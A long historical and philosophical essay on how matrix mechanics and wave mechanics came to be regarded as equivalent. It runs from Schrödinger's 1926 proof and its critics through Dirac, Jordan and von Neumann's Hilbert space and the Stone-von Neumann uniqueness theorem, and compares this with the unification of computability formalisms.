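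Schrödinger's first idea was that an atom can vibrate in two modes at once, like two notes sounding together, and that it emits light at the frequency of the beats between them. This explained the frequencies but not the intensities, and Sommerfeld, Wilhelm Wien and later Hendrik Lorentz all criticised it. Meanwhile, Schrödinger turned to the Stark effect, the splitting of hydrogen's lines in an electric field. To calculate the energy shifts he needed integrals of the form ∫φⱼzφₖ, where z is the position along the field. He found that these vanish unless the two functions have equal magnetic quantum numbers and orbital quantum numbers that differ by one. Spectroscopists already knew these conditions as *selection rules*, which state which transitions produce light. Schrödinger was lucky to find them here, because the field was constant and the calculation involved no radiation.

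Schrödinger then tried formulas for the intensities. He had noticed what he called a "crazy theorem", that the energy Eₙ equals ∫φₙHφₙ. He thought the same integral with two different functions might give the probability of a transition, but that integral is always zero, because it is an off-diagonal entry of the energy matrix. Next he tried the product of one function with the derivative of the other. This gave the right selection rule for the oscillator, where it is in effect the momentum matrix, but it forbade every transition of the rotator. Finally he went back to the integral from the Stark effect. He called these calculations "dogmatic", meaning that they were formal and had no physical mechanism behind them.

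Schrödinger had searched directly for the link with matrix mechanics and failed. He had discussed it at length with the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who couldn't find it either, and a notebook page headed "Connection to Born and Heysenberg" breaks off with the words "I cannot do anything with this". He then turned to the intensities, which matrix mechanics calculated from the entries of the position matrix. He now had an integral that also gave the intensities, so he set the matrix entries equal to it. He still needed a momentum matrix. He first tried putting the derivative of the atom's whole wave function into the integral, but this failed. After a few more days he replaced the derivative with the operator (h/2πi) d/dx, and by 9 March he had his proof.

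This changes one detail in Muller's account, in which Schrödinger learned how to calculate intensities from his own proof, by looking at the matrix formula. The notebooks show that he already had the integral from wave mechanics, but had taken it for the intensity itself. He learned from matrix mechanics that it is an amplitude, which has to be squared to get the intensity. Selection rules could not have revealed the mistake, since a forbidden transition has zero amplitude and zero intensity.

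Matrix mechanics gained at least as much from the argument. Pauli had calculated the energies of hydrogen, but his method eliminated the coordinates, which were needed to calculate the intensities. In general, physicists had needed to find the whole infinite matrix at once, but now they could calculate a single entry from two wave functions. Heisenberg intensely disliked Schrödinger's physical picture, but he told Pauli in June that being able to "actually calculate matrix elements" was the main advantage of the work. Pauli found general formulas for the intensities in the Stark effect, and Schrödinger published them with full credit to him.

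### Lanczos, Pauli and Eckart

Three other people had the integral or something close to it. Infinite matrices had first appeared in Hilbert's work on integral equations, and in December 1925 Kornel Lanczos, in Frankfurt, used that theory to reformulate matrix mechanics in terms of continuous functions. His formula resembled Schrödinger's, but wave mechanics did not yet exist, so he had no wave equation to select the functions that belong to a particular atom. Schrödinger heard of the paper from Max Planck and from his own assistant in early March, in the middle of his search. He cited it but decided that it led in the wrong direction.

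Pauli described his version in a letter to Jordan of 12 April 1926, which the mathematician B. L. van der Waerden discovered in 1972. Pauli used the same integral in a purely formal way and drew no immediate conclusions about radiation. Blum and Jähnert found no surviving evidence of how he arrived at his version, but he expected the matrices to be connected in some way to beats between matter waves, much as Schrödinger had thought in January.

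Carl Eckart, an American physicist, published his version in September. He also wrote out the expansion of Aφₖ in terms of the φⱼ, which is the obvious way to recover an operator from its matrix. To apply A to ψ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, one reads the coefficients of each Aφₖ from the kth column, multiplies Aφₖ by cₖ, and adds the results. These sums are infinite and may not converge.

### The missing converse

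If one starts from matrices, each matrix must have a corresponding operator, and the matrices for an atom must also determine its wave functions.

In a footnote, Schrödinger wrote that at most one linear differential operator can belong to a given matrix, but conceded that "we have not proved" that one always exists. If every entry in the first column of a matrix is 1, for example, the operator would have to turn φ₁ into φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + …. This is not a wave function, because the integral of its square would be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

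Matrix mechanics excluded this example, but only indirectly. Because Qₙₘ is the conjugate of Qₘₙ, the first diagonal entry of Q² is the sum of the squared sizes of the entries in the first column of Q. If Q² exists, that sum is finite. The founders of matrix mechanics assumed that Q² and all the other polynomials exist, which Muller finds "as baffling as it is bold". One would also need to know that any suitable P and Q give operators that are multiplication and differentiation, perhaps in different coordinates, and von Neumann proved this only in 1931.

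Schrödinger argued that the matrix Q determines the wave functions. Anyone who has Q can calculate its powers, and the entries of Qⁿ should equal ∫qⁿφⱼφₖ dq. These integrals are the *moments* of the function φⱼφₖ, and he wrote that "under very general assumptions" the moments of a function determine it. Q would then fix all the products φⱼφₖ, and therefore the functions themselves.

This works for the oscillator. The entry for level 0 is ½ in X², ¾ in X⁴, and 0 in every odd power. These are the moments of the bell curve e^(−x²)/√π, which is the square of φ₀, and no other curve has the same moments. But moments do not always determine a function. In the 1890s Thomas Stieltjes found that e^(−s) and e^(−s)(1 + sin s), where s is the fourth root of x, have the same moments on the positive numbers. This ambiguity mostly did not arise in the problems Schrödinger solved, because the wave function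 of a bound electron in them falls off at least exponentially with distance, which guarantees uniqueness.

Muller raises five objections to the moment argument, some more serious than others. Schrödinger assumed that his functions were real and positive, but the oscillator's φ₁ is negative on one side and the rotator's functions are complex. He cannot have meant "positive" literally, because the product of two positive functions has a positive integral, so they cannot be orthogonal. The argument also doesn't need positive functions, because (φ₀ + φ₁)² is never negative, its moments follow from the matrix, and one can recover the sign of φ₁ from it. The rotator has real solutions with the same energies as the complex ones, and in June 1926 Schrödinger was still telling Lorentz that the wave function was surely fundamentally real-valued.

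The moments are infinite for an electron that flies past an atom, because its wave function does not fall off fast enough. Max Born used such functions to describe collisions in the summer of 1926. Muller also objects that Schrödinger never checked whether functions recovered from Q would give the right P. Finally, he objects that nobody has shown that the powers of Q always meet Hans Hamburger's 1920 condition for a solution to exist. This is less of a worry for the diagonal entries, because the numbers that have to be positive are sums of squares, provided that the powers of Q multiply in the normal way.

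In 1997 Muller thought that von Neumann's uniqueness theorem had eventually established this part of the equivalence, but he retracted this claim in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics (Addendum)* (1999). He had used the theorem to show that there are as many complete orthonormal lists as suitable pairs of matrices. When a colleague, N. P. Landsman, asked him what the theorem had to do with it, he realised that simple counting gives the same result, and that neither the theorem nor the counting shows that Schrödinger's integrals match the lists with the matrices. Often they can't, because some of the integrals don't exist. For example, the lowest state of hydrogen has a sharp point at the nucleus, so one cannot keep differentiating it, and its average sixth power of momentum is infinite.

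Muller considered relaxing the requirement to piecewise smooth functions, but found a counterexample to that too, an oscillator with a nowhere differentiable function added to its potential. He writes that its lowest state is nowhere twice differentiable. If the added function is continuous, the wave equation guarantees that the state has a second derivative, but the counterexample still works because the third doesn't exist. He concludes that anyone who calls the theories equivalent in Schrödinger's intended sense is wrong even today.

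That depends on requiring every power of P and Q to have a matrix. The energy of hydrogen contains the second power of momentum, and no calculation of 1926 needed the sixth. Muller himself had written two years earlier that a physicist is "in business" as long as enough of the polynomials exist. The hydrogen example therefore counts against the postulate that every polynomial is a physical quantity, a postulate that matrix mechanics could have dropped with little loss.

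### Differences the argument left out

Even a complete proof about operators would have covered only part of each theory. Matrix mechanics had nothing that corresponds to a wave function. In wave mechanics an electron might be in the state φ₁, or φ₂, or a mixture of the two, whereas the matrices describe all of an atom's transitions together and do not specify its current state. Heisenberg had regarded eliminating such states as an achievement. In 1972 he said that "we did not know what the word 'state' could mean".

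Muller also argues that the two theories' predictions differed. If the electron is a cloud, a detector that covers part of the cloud should register part of the charge. By the formula e|ψ|², about 32 percent of the charge of a hydrogen electron in its lowest state lies within one Bohr radius of the nucleus. Matrix mechanics gives no reason to expect that anyone could find 32 percent of an electron's charge, and nobody has. Such a measurement could in principle have decided between the theories.

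This is a fair point about wave mechanics as Schrödinger understood it, but the cloud played no part in calculating energies, and physicists soon discarded it while keeping the equation. Leaving the cloud out of the theory removes this disagreement, but it also removes the part Schrödinger cared about most. He thought wave mechanics was better because it gave a picture of what happens inside an atom, and he said so in the same paper where he called the theories "completely equivalent from the mathematical point of view".

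Hanson (1961), in *Are wave mechanics and matrix mechanics equivalent theories?*, had made a similar distinction. He argued that Schrödinger and Eckart had dealt only with the formal identity of two calculi, which does not make the two equivalent as physical theories. The charge cloud is a good example of this. Muller thinks Hanson still conceded too much, because Hanson took the proofs to show that each theory can be translated into the other. In 1926 nobody could have translated the sentence "The scattered electron is detected in spatial region A" into matrix mechanics, which represented position as an infinite table of numbers and had no spatial regions.

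### What Schrödinger was trying to prove

Most of these criticisms assume that Schrödinger wanted an isomorphism between the whole mathematical structures of the two theories. Perovic (2008), in *Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct*, denies that he did. On his reading, Schrödinger had been struck in his first two papers that the wave equation reproduced the energy levels of Bohr's atom, and he wanted to know whether matrix mechanics gave the same levels. Building the matrices from the waves was enough to show this. Deriving the waves from the matrices was a side issue, which would explain why he left part of that derivation to a footnote and only sketched the rest.

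The order of the paper gives Perovic some support, because Schrödinger remarks that he "might reasonably have used the singular" for the two theories before he reaches the moment argument. Perovic also doubts that anyone at the time believed the theories' predictions fully agreed. Experiments on the scattering of radiation, by Compton and Simon and by Bothe and Geiger, had already raised doubts about continuous accounts of it, and Schrödinger did not accept until 1927 that they settled the matter.

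Schrödinger did, however, claim the converse. He wrote that the equivalence "actually exists, and it also exists conversely", and he offered the moments as the reason. Perovic has to treat Schrödinger's phrase about complete mathematical equivalence as an overstatement, and it probably was one. On 11 March, two days after finishing the proof, Schrödinger told Planck that the theories were "almost identical" on the formal level. He seems to have known that something was missing, thought it minor, and published the stronger claim anyway.

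The notebooks fit neither reading very well. Perovic is right that they show no early plan for an isomorphism, but they do not show Schrödinger trying to confirm Bohr's atom either. He wanted to calculate intensities, which the energy levels do not contain, and he hoped to abandon Bohr's picture of an atom that sits in one state and then jumps to another. In November he was still criticising Born for keeping that picture. Blum and Jähnert describe him as building a bridge to matrix mechanics by picking out the expressions that could serve as Heisenberg's matrices, and this seems closest to the evidence. It also helps explain why the result is one-sided, since he needed to calculate matrices from his waves but had no practical use for the reverse.

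### Change over time

In March 1926 matrix mechanics had an equation for how any quantity changes over time, and wave mechanics had none. Schrödinger matched the equations of motion by giving each matrix entry the frequency that Bohr's condition requires, which the waves themselves did not yet supply. Agreement about operators therefore did not establish agreement about dynamics, which he could not have proved before June, when he introduced the time-dependent wave equation. Under that equation, each φₖ acquires the factor e^(−2πiEₖt/h). For a mixture of φₘ and φₙ, the average position then contains the entry Qₘₙ, oscillating at the frequency (Eₘ − Eₙ)/h, as in matrix mechanics.

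*The Dual Dynamical Foundation of Orthodox Quantum Mechanics* (2024) tries to derive the equivalence of matrix and wave mechanics from the dynamics. It starts from a single action functional, the kind of quantity from which physicists derive equations of motion. From this it obtains both ways a quantum state changes in von Neumann's theory, smoothly between measurements and suddenly when someone makes one. The equivalence is supposed to follow from the formal requirements on that functional. This argument concerns the finished theory, so it cannot fill the gap in Schrödinger's paper, which he wrote before he had a law for how quantum states change over time.

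*The Dual Dynamical Foundation of Orthodox Quantum Mechanics* also claims that the commutation relation already follows from Schrödinger's first derivation of the wave equation in 1926. Muller had written that Schrödinger introduced the operators for position and momentum only to construct the matrices. Both could be right if Schrödinger didn't notice that the relation followed from his derivation. The notebooks suggest he didn't, because his first momentum matrix was wrong and he needed several more days to find the operator that gives the commutation relation.

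## The common theory of Dirac, Jordan and von Neumann, 1926 to 1932

Schrödinger's argument of March 1926 turned waves into matrices, but physicists still had two theories. Later that year Paul Dirac, who was visiting Copenhagen, and Pascual Jordan, in Göttingen, independently found a single theory that contained both. Their papers reached two journals sixteen days apart, and on Christmas Eve Dirac wrote to Jordan that Jordan's work was "equivalent to my own work in all essential points". This *transformation theory* relied on a "function" that cannot exist. In 1927 von Neumann found a way to avoid using that function, and his method also gave the first rigorous account of how matrices and waves are related.

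### Probability amplitudes

The new theory grew out of Born's work on collisions. When an electron hits an atom, its wave spreads in all directions. Born proposed that the probability of the electron going in a given direction is the squared size of the part of the wave that travels that way, though he added the squaring only in a footnote. Pauli extended the idea to position and momentum, and Heisenberg interpreted the entries of certain matrices in the same way. Duncan and Janssen (2012), in *(Never) Mind your p's and q's*, describe how Dirac and Jordan generalised these ideas to any two measurable quantities.

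Suppose that A and B are two such quantities, with possible values a and b. For each pair of values there is a complex number (a/b), the *probability amplitude*. If B is known to have the value b, the probability of finding A between a and a + da is |(a/b)|² da. Amplitudes combine by the rule

(a/c) = ∫ (a/b)(b/c) db

with a sum in place of the integral if B has separate values. For example, a particle might get from a source c to a detector a through either of two slits, b₁ and b₂. Its amplitude is then (a/b₁)(b₁/c) + (a/b₂)(b₂/c). If both products are 0.1, the probability is 0.2², or 0.04, which is twice the sum of the separate probabilities. If one product is 0.1 and the other is −0.1, the particle never arrives.

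The same numbers convert one description of a state into another, much as a table of numbers converts the coordinates of a point when we rotate the axes. The formula ψ(a) = ∫(a/b)ψ(b) db turns a wave function that depends on b into one that depends on a. Dirac pointed out that if A is position and B is energy, the amplitudes are Schrödinger's solutions. For the oscillator, (x/n) is φₙ(x), which is a wave if we fix n and a table with a row for every position and a column for every energy level if we let both x and n vary.

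Matrix mechanics had needed such a table from the start. Solving a problem meant finding a matrix that made the energy diagonal, and Heisenberg told Jordan in November 1926 that Schrödinger's wave functions were the entries of that matrix. Matrix mechanics had in effect been using energy as its coordinate, while wave mechanics used position, and momentum would work equally well.

Dirac worked out the conversions first and brought in probabilities only in the last two sections of his paper. Jordan began with postulates about probabilities and hoped to derive everything else from them, including the commutation relation. He assumed that the amplitude for a momentum p, given a position q, is e^(−2πipq/h). This amplitude always has size 1, so if we know the position exactly, every momentum is equally likely. He then planned to transform position and momentum into other quantities, as in classical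 mechanics. But these transformations do not change which values a quantity can have. Position can be any number, while the energy of an oscillator goes up in steps, so no such transformation turns one into the other. By June 1927 Jordan had noticed the problem and adopted Dirac's approach.

### The delta function

Both versions also needed the amplitude for finding a particle at x when we know that it is at x′. This has to be zero unless x and x′ are equal. But if we use it to convert the position description into itself, it has to leave every wave function unchanged. Dirac wrote it as δ(x − x′), where

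δ(x) = 0 for x ≠ 0, and ∫δ(x) dx = 1

No function has both properties, because a function that is zero except at one point has integral zero. A box of width w and height 1/w can approximate δ, and its area is always 1. But getting a probability requires squaring the amplitude, and the squared box has area 1/w, which grows without limit as the box gets narrower.

Von Neumann called these properties "absurd". Laurent Schwartz made the delta function rigorous in the late 1940s by treating it as something other than a function. Muller warns that some of Dirac's expressions, such as the inner product of two delta functions, are still undefined under this treatment.

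### Von Neumann's objection

Von Neumann arrived in Göttingen in the autumn of 1926, aged 22, with a new degree in chemical engineering and a doctoral thesis on set theory. Landsman (2019) writes in *Quantum theory and functional analysis* that Hilbert had invited him to work on proof theory, but that von Neumann spent most of the year on quantum mechanics. He first helped Hilbert and Lothar Nordheim put Jordan's postulates on a mathematical footing. Their paper still relied on the delta function, and by the time it appeared in 1928, von Neumann's own work had made it obsolete.

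Duncan (2025), in *Von Neumann's 1927 Trilogy on the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, translates the May 1927 paper in which von Neumann explained what had gone wrong in Dirac's approach. A sequence c₁, c₂, c₃, … gives a number for every whole number n, and a wave function gives a number for every point x on a line. Sums over n correspond to integrals over x, so Dirac treated the whole numbers and the line as two cases of the same thing.

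If the analogy between sequences and functions held, operators would have the same form in both cases. An operator on sequences has a table of entries hₘₙ and turns c into the sequence whose mth term is Σₙ hₘₙcₙ. An operator on functions should then have a continuous table h(x, y) and turn ψ into ∫h(x, y)ψ(y) dy. This fails even for the identity operator, which leaves everything unchanged. For sequences, its table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, but for functions no table works, because the diagonal has no width and the integral is the same whatever numbers we put there. The analogy can be kept only by treating the delta function as an ordinary function, which it is not.

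### Sequences and functions

Von Neumann stopped trying to match the whole numbers with the points of a line. He matched the *sequences* with the *functions* instead. He allowed only sequences for which Σ|cₙ|² is finite and only functions for which ∫|ψ|² dx is finite. Given a complete orthonormal list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, like the one in Schrödinger's mapping, the correspondence works as follows:

1. A function ψ corresponds to the sequence with the terms cₙ = ∫φₙψ dx. (If φₙ is complex, one uses its conjugate.) The sum of |cₙ|² equals ∫|ψ|² dx, so it is finite.
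2. Conversely, suppose that we start from any sequence with a finite sum of squares. Frigyes Riesz and Ernst Fischer proved in 1907 that the sums c₁φ₁ + … + c_Nφ_N approach some allowed function ψ as N grows, in the sense that the integral of the squared difference tends to zero.
3. Adding two functions corresponds to adding their sequences, and likewise for multiplying by a number. The inner product, which determines lengths and angles, is also the same on both sides.

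Two functions count as the same if the integral of their squared difference is zero, for example if they differ only at a single point. With this convention the correspondence is one-to-one, so the two spaces are isomorphic. In von Neumann's words, they are "with absolute mathematical rigor, identical".

He then defined an abstract Hilbert space by the properties they share. It is an infinite-dimensional vector space with an inner product, it contains the limits of its convergent sequences, and some countable list of its elements comes arbitrarily close to every element. Any two spaces with these properties are isomorphic. Much of the mathematics was about twenty years old. Erhard Schmidt had described the space of sequences in 1908, but Landsman points out that Hilbert and his school had little interest in abstract definitions of this kind.

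To show that matrix and wave mechanics are equivalent, one has to translate the operators as well as the wave functions. Duncan writes that the identity of the two theories is "nothing more or less than" this isomorphism, but that cannot be quite right, because the spaces of wave functions for an oscillator and a hydrogen atom are also isomorphic, and these are different physical systems. If T turns functions into sequences and A is an operator on functions, the corresponding operator on sequences is TAT⁻¹, which turns a sequence into a function, applies A, and turns the result back into a sequence. Its matrix entries are the ones Schrödinger gave. Earman points out in *As Revealing in the Breach as in the Observance* that this translation preserves both the possible values of a quantity and its average in any state.

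Since T can be reversed, every operator on sequences also corresponds to an operator on functions. Schrödinger had been unable to show this for his matrices in 1926. A matrix whose first column is all 1s is no longer a counterexample, because the same infinite sum rules it out as an operator on sequences.

Von Neumann said his approach was basically the one behind Schrödinger's proof. Muller thinks this could hardly be more wrong historically. Schrödinger expanded functions in terms of the φₙ to calculate matrices. He did not treat the coefficients as the state of an atom in matrix mechanics, which had no states.

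### One state in both notations

The oscillator, in the same units as before, shows how the translation works. Take an equal mixture, or *superposition*, of the two lowest waves:

ψ = (φ₀ + φ₁)/√2 = π^(−1/4) e^(−x²/2) (1 + √2 x)/√2

The average position is ∫xψ² dx. Squaring the bracket gives 1 + 2√2 x + 2x². After we multiply by x, the contributions of the first and last terms cancel between the left and right sides, which leaves

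(√2/√π) ∫x² e^(−x²) dx = √2/2 ≈ 0.707

As a sequence, the same state is (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0, …). Multiplying it by the position matrix gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.707, 0, …). To get the average position, we multiply this result term by term with the original sequence and add the products, which gives 0.707 × 0.5 + 0.707 × 0.5 = 0.707.

The two calculations also agree at later times. Because the two energies differ by hν, φ₁ gains a factor of e^(−2πiνt) relative to φ₀, and the second term of the sequence gains the same factor. Both calculations then give an average of 0.707 cos(2πνt), which oscillates at the classical frequency.

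### Position without the delta function

No allowed function describes a particle at exactly one point. Von Neumann instead used the probability that the particle is in a given interval. This loses nothing physically, because every measurement of position has limited precision. Each interval has a *projection operator* E, which sets a function to zero outside the interval and leaves it unchanged inside. The probability of finding the particle in the interval is the inner product of ψ with Eψ.

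Suppose we want the probability that the oscillator in the example is to the right of the centre. The matrix of E has the entries ∫φⱼφₖ dx, taken over positive x only, and it begins like this:

| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 | 0.399 |
| **1** | 0.399 | 0.5 |

The other entries don't matter, because the other terms of the sequence are zero. The probability is half the sum of these four numbers, or about 0.899, which equals the area under ψ² to the right of zero. Matrices can therefore express the statement that a detector finds an electron in some region. Muller had given this statement as an example of what the matrix mechanics of 1926 could not express.

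Other quantities also need projections. In 1927 mathematicians could construct them for all *bounded* symmetric operators, which multiply the length of a function by at most some fixed factor. The operators for position, momentum and the energy of most systems are unbounded. Von Neumann constructed the projections for position and momentum directly, and published a general proof two years later.

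This also solved the problem of hydrogen. An electron that has escaped from the atom can have any positive energy, and a matrix with one row for each level cannot list a continuous range of energies on its diagonal. Von Neumann's theory does not require a diagonal matrix. For example, one can calculate the hydrogen energy matrix from oscillator functions, and the resulting non-diagonal matrix determines both the discrete and the continuous energies.

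### The uniqueness theorem

To apply quantum mechanics to a classical system, physicists replaced its positions and momenta with operators that obey the commutation relation. Many pairs of operators obey it, and if some led to different predictions, physicists could not choose between them from the relation alone. Two pairs lead to the same predictions if they are *unitarily equivalent*, that is, if they differ only by a change of coordinates that preserves lengths and angles. In February 1930 the American mathematician Marshall Stone announced a theorem that every suitable pair is unitarily equivalent to Schrödinger's, which consists of multiplication by x and differentiation.

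Even stating the theorem takes some care. The function 1/√(1 + x²) has a finite integral when squared, but if we first multiply it by x, the integral becomes infinite. Position therefore turns some allowed functions into forbidden ones, and an equation such as PX − XP = −i (in units where h/2π is 1) makes sense only for some functions. Weyl had avoided the difficulty by using the exponentials

U(s) = e^(−isP) and V(t) = e^(itX)

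In Schrödinger's version, U(s) moves a wave a distance s to the right and V(t) multiplies it by e^(itx). Neither changes the length of a function, so one can apply them to any allowed function. If we apply V(t) and then U(s), the wave ψ(x) becomes e^(it(x−s))ψ(x − s). In the opposite order it becomes e^(itx)ψ(x − s). The two results differ by a constant factor:

U(s)V(t) = e^(−ist) V(t)U(s)

This is the *Weyl form* of the commutation relation. The original equation is the *Heisenberg form*.

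Stone had only sketched a proof, which he could not finish because he could not show that certain operators were self-adjoint, as an operator must be to represent a measurable quantity. Von Neumann sent him a different proof in October 1930 and published it in 1931. He averaged all the products of a shift and a multiplication, weighted by a bell curve, and showed that the result is essentially a projection onto the lowest state of an oscillator. Each independent state that this projection leaves unchanged generates one copy of Schrödinger's operators. Any continuous families U and V that satisfy the Weyl form therefore consist of one or more such copies. The theorem also holds for any finite number of positions and momenta. It is usually named after both men, but Earman thinks "Stone's conjecture" and "von Neumann's theorem" would be more accurate.

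### Does the theorem prove the equivalence?

Earman gives two reasons for rejecting the common account, in which von Neumann's uniqueness theorem finally proved that matrix and wave mechanics are equivalent.

One limitation is that the theorem applies only to the Weyl form, whereas matrix mechanics used the Heisenberg form. One can try to derive the Weyl form from the Heisenberg form by expanding the exponentials as power series, but the series may not converge for unbounded operators. Stone thought that the Weyl form just made the Heisenberg form precise. Von Neumann called the derivation "formal", which suggests that he saw a gap. In 1958 Jacques Dixmier still did not know whether the Heisenberg form was enough for the theorem. He proved that it is enough if P² + X², essentially the energy of an oscillator, is self-adjoint in a suitable sense. Edward Nelson published the first counterexample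 in 1959.

A particle on a circle of circumference L gives operators that satisfy the Heisenberg form but not the Weyl form. If the circle is cut at one point, x runs from −L/2 to L/2, and the operators −i d/dx and multiplication by x obey the Heisenberg form for every smooth wave that vanishes near the cut. But a shift by L brings every wave back to where it started, so U(L) changes nothing. The Weyl form would then require V(t) to equal e^(−iLt)V(t), which is false unless Lt is a multiple of 2π. These operators are not equivalent to Schrödinger's on a line, since a change of coordinates cannot turn a position limited to the range from −L/2 to L/2 into one that can be any number. Earman accepts that it may be right to object here that a circle is a different physical system, and notes that anyone who measures L knows which operators to use.

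His other reason is that von Neumann did not use the theorem to prove the two theories equivalent. That proof was one of the announced aims of von Neumann's 1932 book, *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, but he never mentions there the theorem he had published the year before. He relies on the isomorphism between sequences and functions. Any pairs of operators that are not equivalent to Schrödinger's can still be written as matrices or as operators on waves, so they do not count against the translation.

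In his 1997 paper, Muller agreed with Earman about the main argument, because he used the Riesz-Fischer theorem to prove that the two spaces of states are isomorphic. He used the uniqueness theorem only to match pairs of matrices with orthonormal lists of waves, a step he later retracted. He also made the mistake that Earman describes, stating the uniqueness theorem as if it covered every irreducible pair of self-adjoint operators (one that does not split into independent parts) that obeys the commutation relation.

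Earman seems right about what von Neumann's book proves. The uniqueness theorem is still relevant to whether one can always get back from the matrices to Schrödinger's waves, a question he left open in 1926. Wave mechanics used two particular operators, but matrix mechanics accepted any P and Q that obeyed its rules. The theorem shows that such P and Q come from Schrödinger's operators if they also satisfy the Weyl form, which nobody had included in matrix mechanics.

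### Where uniqueness fails

The difference between the two forms of the relation matters in the *Aharonov-Bohm effect*. A long coil contains a magnetic field, and charged particles pass on either side of the coil without entering it. The interference pattern they form on a screen depends on the magnetic flux inside the coil, even though the field outside is zero and classical physics predicts no effect on the particles.

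In quantum mechanics, the momentum operators contain a term from the vector potential, which determines the field but need not be zero outside the coil. The difference between P₁P₂ and P₂P₁, where P₁ and P₂ are the momenta in two directions, is proportional to the field at the particle's position. The field is zero wherever the particle can go, so the Heisenberg form holds. The Weyl form also requires shifts over any distance to give the same result in either order. Moving a wave east and then north may take it past one side of the coil, while moving it north and then east takes it past the other. The two results differ by a phase proportional to the flux. If the phase is half a turn, they have opposite signs, and bright fringes become dark. If it is a whole number of turns, the results are the same, and the operators are again equivalent to Schrödinger's.

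Helmut Reeh first connected the effect to this gap in 1988, almost thirty years after Aharonov and Bohm's paper. Earman does not think the connection replaces the usual explanation. To predict the pattern on the screen, one still has to solve the wave equation, which includes choosing how the wave behaves at the surface of the coil.

With infinitely many positions and momenta, uniqueness fails even for the Weyl form. This happens in quantum field theory, where a field behaves like an infinite collection of oscillators. Moving the centre of an oscillator by a distance d adds a constant to X, which does not affect the commutation relation in either form. The inner product of the old lowest state and the new one is e^(−d²/4), or about 0.78 if d is 1. For a collection of oscillators, we multiply the inner products, which gives about 0.08 for ten oscillators moved by 1 and about 10⁻¹¹ for a hundred.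 For infinitely many, the product is zero, and no unitary change of coordinates connects the old operators with the new ones. If the distances shrink fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite, the old and new operators remain equivalent.

In 1952 Léon van Hove found this problem in a simple model of a field that interacts with fixed sources. The states of the interacting field were not combinations of the states of the free field, so physicists could not calculate them by the usual method of starting from the free field and adding corrections. Arthur Wightman and Silvan Schweber explained in 1955 that in models of this kind each interaction strength may need its own operators, which are not equivalent to those for other strengths. Fields whose particles have different masses also need inequivalent operators, as do infinitely large systems at different temperatures. The commutation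 relation therefore no longer determines which operators to use, and physicists must also take the system's energy into account.

### What each theory lost and gained

Matrix mechanics regained the states that Heisenberg had been proud of eliminating, now represented as sequences. These states allowed it to describe collisions and free electrons. Multiplying a state ψ by −1, or by any complex number of absolute value 1, changes no prediction, so ψ has a feature that cannot be observed. Von Neumann disliked this and preferred to describe a state by the projection onto it, which is the same for ψ and −ψ.

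Wave mechanics kept Schrödinger's equation but dropped his picture of the atom. In that picture, 32 percent of the electron's charge in hydrogen lay within one Bohr radius of the nucleus. The 32 percent became the chance of finding the whole electron there. The theory could now also give probabilities for any measurable quantity. Muller regards the change from charge to probability as a change in the theory itself, because it replaced a deterministic account of atoms with an indeterministic one. He therefore rejects the usual description of it as a new interpretation of the same formalism.

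The combined theory also covered cases that neither original theory described. In another 1927 paper, von Neumann considered large collections of systems in different states. Suppose half of a collection of oscillators are in the state φ₀ and half are in φ₁. Their average position is 0, because an oscillator in either state is equally likely to be found on either side. The superposition of the two states has the same probabilities for the two energies, but its average position is 0.707. Von Neumann described both cases by a matrix U. For the collection, U has two entries of ½ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the superposition, all four entries in the top left corner are ½. In both cases, the average position is the sum of the diagonal entries of XU. The theory could also include spin, a property of the electron whose state is just a pair of complex numbers.

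A few statements still have no translation. Muller's example, that the wave function has the value 0.24 + 0.11i at a certain point, corresponds to nothing in the language of sequences. This matters little, because functions that differ only at a single point count as the same element of Hilbert space, so the value at one point has no meaning in Hilbert space either.

Muller concludes that von Neumann's work made the final versions of the two theories equivalent, and that nobody could have proved this in March 1926. Expressing the probability of a position in terms of matrices requires the projections for position, which von Neumann constructed only in 1927.

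## What made the two unifications possible

The histories of computability and quantum mechanics suggest six conditions that may have helped people to unify their formalisms:

- a target that people could recognise without using any of the formalisms
- agreement on worked examples before anyone had a proof
- a device for coding one formalism inside another
- willingness to change a formalism until it matched
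- people in close contact who knew both formalisms
- a more general framework that contained both

A condition that was also present where formalisms failed to agree was not sufficient for unification, so the failures matter as much as the successes. Two failures come from computability. Machines that store real numbers exactly and machines that read approximations differ on whether the exponential function is computable, and Kleene's schemes and the continuous functionals differ from type 3 upwards. A third failure comes from physics and involved many of the people who unified quantum mechanics.

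### Two theories of radiation that did not merge

In March 1926 neither matrix nor wave mechanics could explain how an atom and its light act on each other. Schrödinger thought this might be the "cardinal question" of atomic physics. Born and Jordan wanted to treat the electromagnetic field as another quantum system, with matrices for the field strengths, while Schrödinger wanted to keep Maxwell's classical equations. In his plan, the electron's wave would supply the charges and currents that produce the field, and the field would enter the wave equation.

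As Blum and Jähnert point out, both sides wanted a single dynamical theory of atoms and light. The two sides pursued it separately into the 1930s, and both ran into serious difficulties, Schrödinger sooner than the others. Nobody found a translation between the two approaches, and quantum electrodynamics eventually developed from the quantised field. The comparison with 1926 is imperfect, because neither approach was complete enough for an equivalence proof.

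### A target that does not depend on the formalism

People could calculate long before they had a definition of calculation, so Kleene could look for a calculable function that the lambda calculus missed, and Gödel could reject Church's proposal as unsatisfactory. Neither would have made sense if "calculable" had meant only "lambda-definable".

Logicians did change their description of this target. According to the University of Helsinki's *Computability Course Lecture 1*, which draws on Gandy and Sieg, people at Princeton in the early 1930s thought of calculating a function as deriving its values in a system of logic. Turing instead described a person calculating with pencil and paper. *Effective computation by human and machine* argues that, if Gandy and Sieg are right about 1936, the idea has changed again since then, because computer scientists now mean calculation by finite machines.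 Throughout, nobody stopped counting addition or Ackermann's function as calculable, so the target was stable enough to test a definition against.

The physicists were trying to explain the light that atoms emit. In 1926 they could not observe energy levels directly and had to infer them from spectral lines. They also knew how bright the lines were and which expected lines were missing. Bohr's *correspondence principle* of 1918 had connected these facts with the motion of the electron. Any periodic motion is a sum of vibrations at whole-number multiples of a basic frequency. Bohr took the strength of the vibration at k times that frequency as a guide to how often the atom jumps k levels. An oscillator vibrates only at its basic frequency, so it can jump only one level at a time. Heisenberg's matrix entries took over the role of these strengths, and Schrödinger recognised the right integral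 because it was zero for the missing lines.

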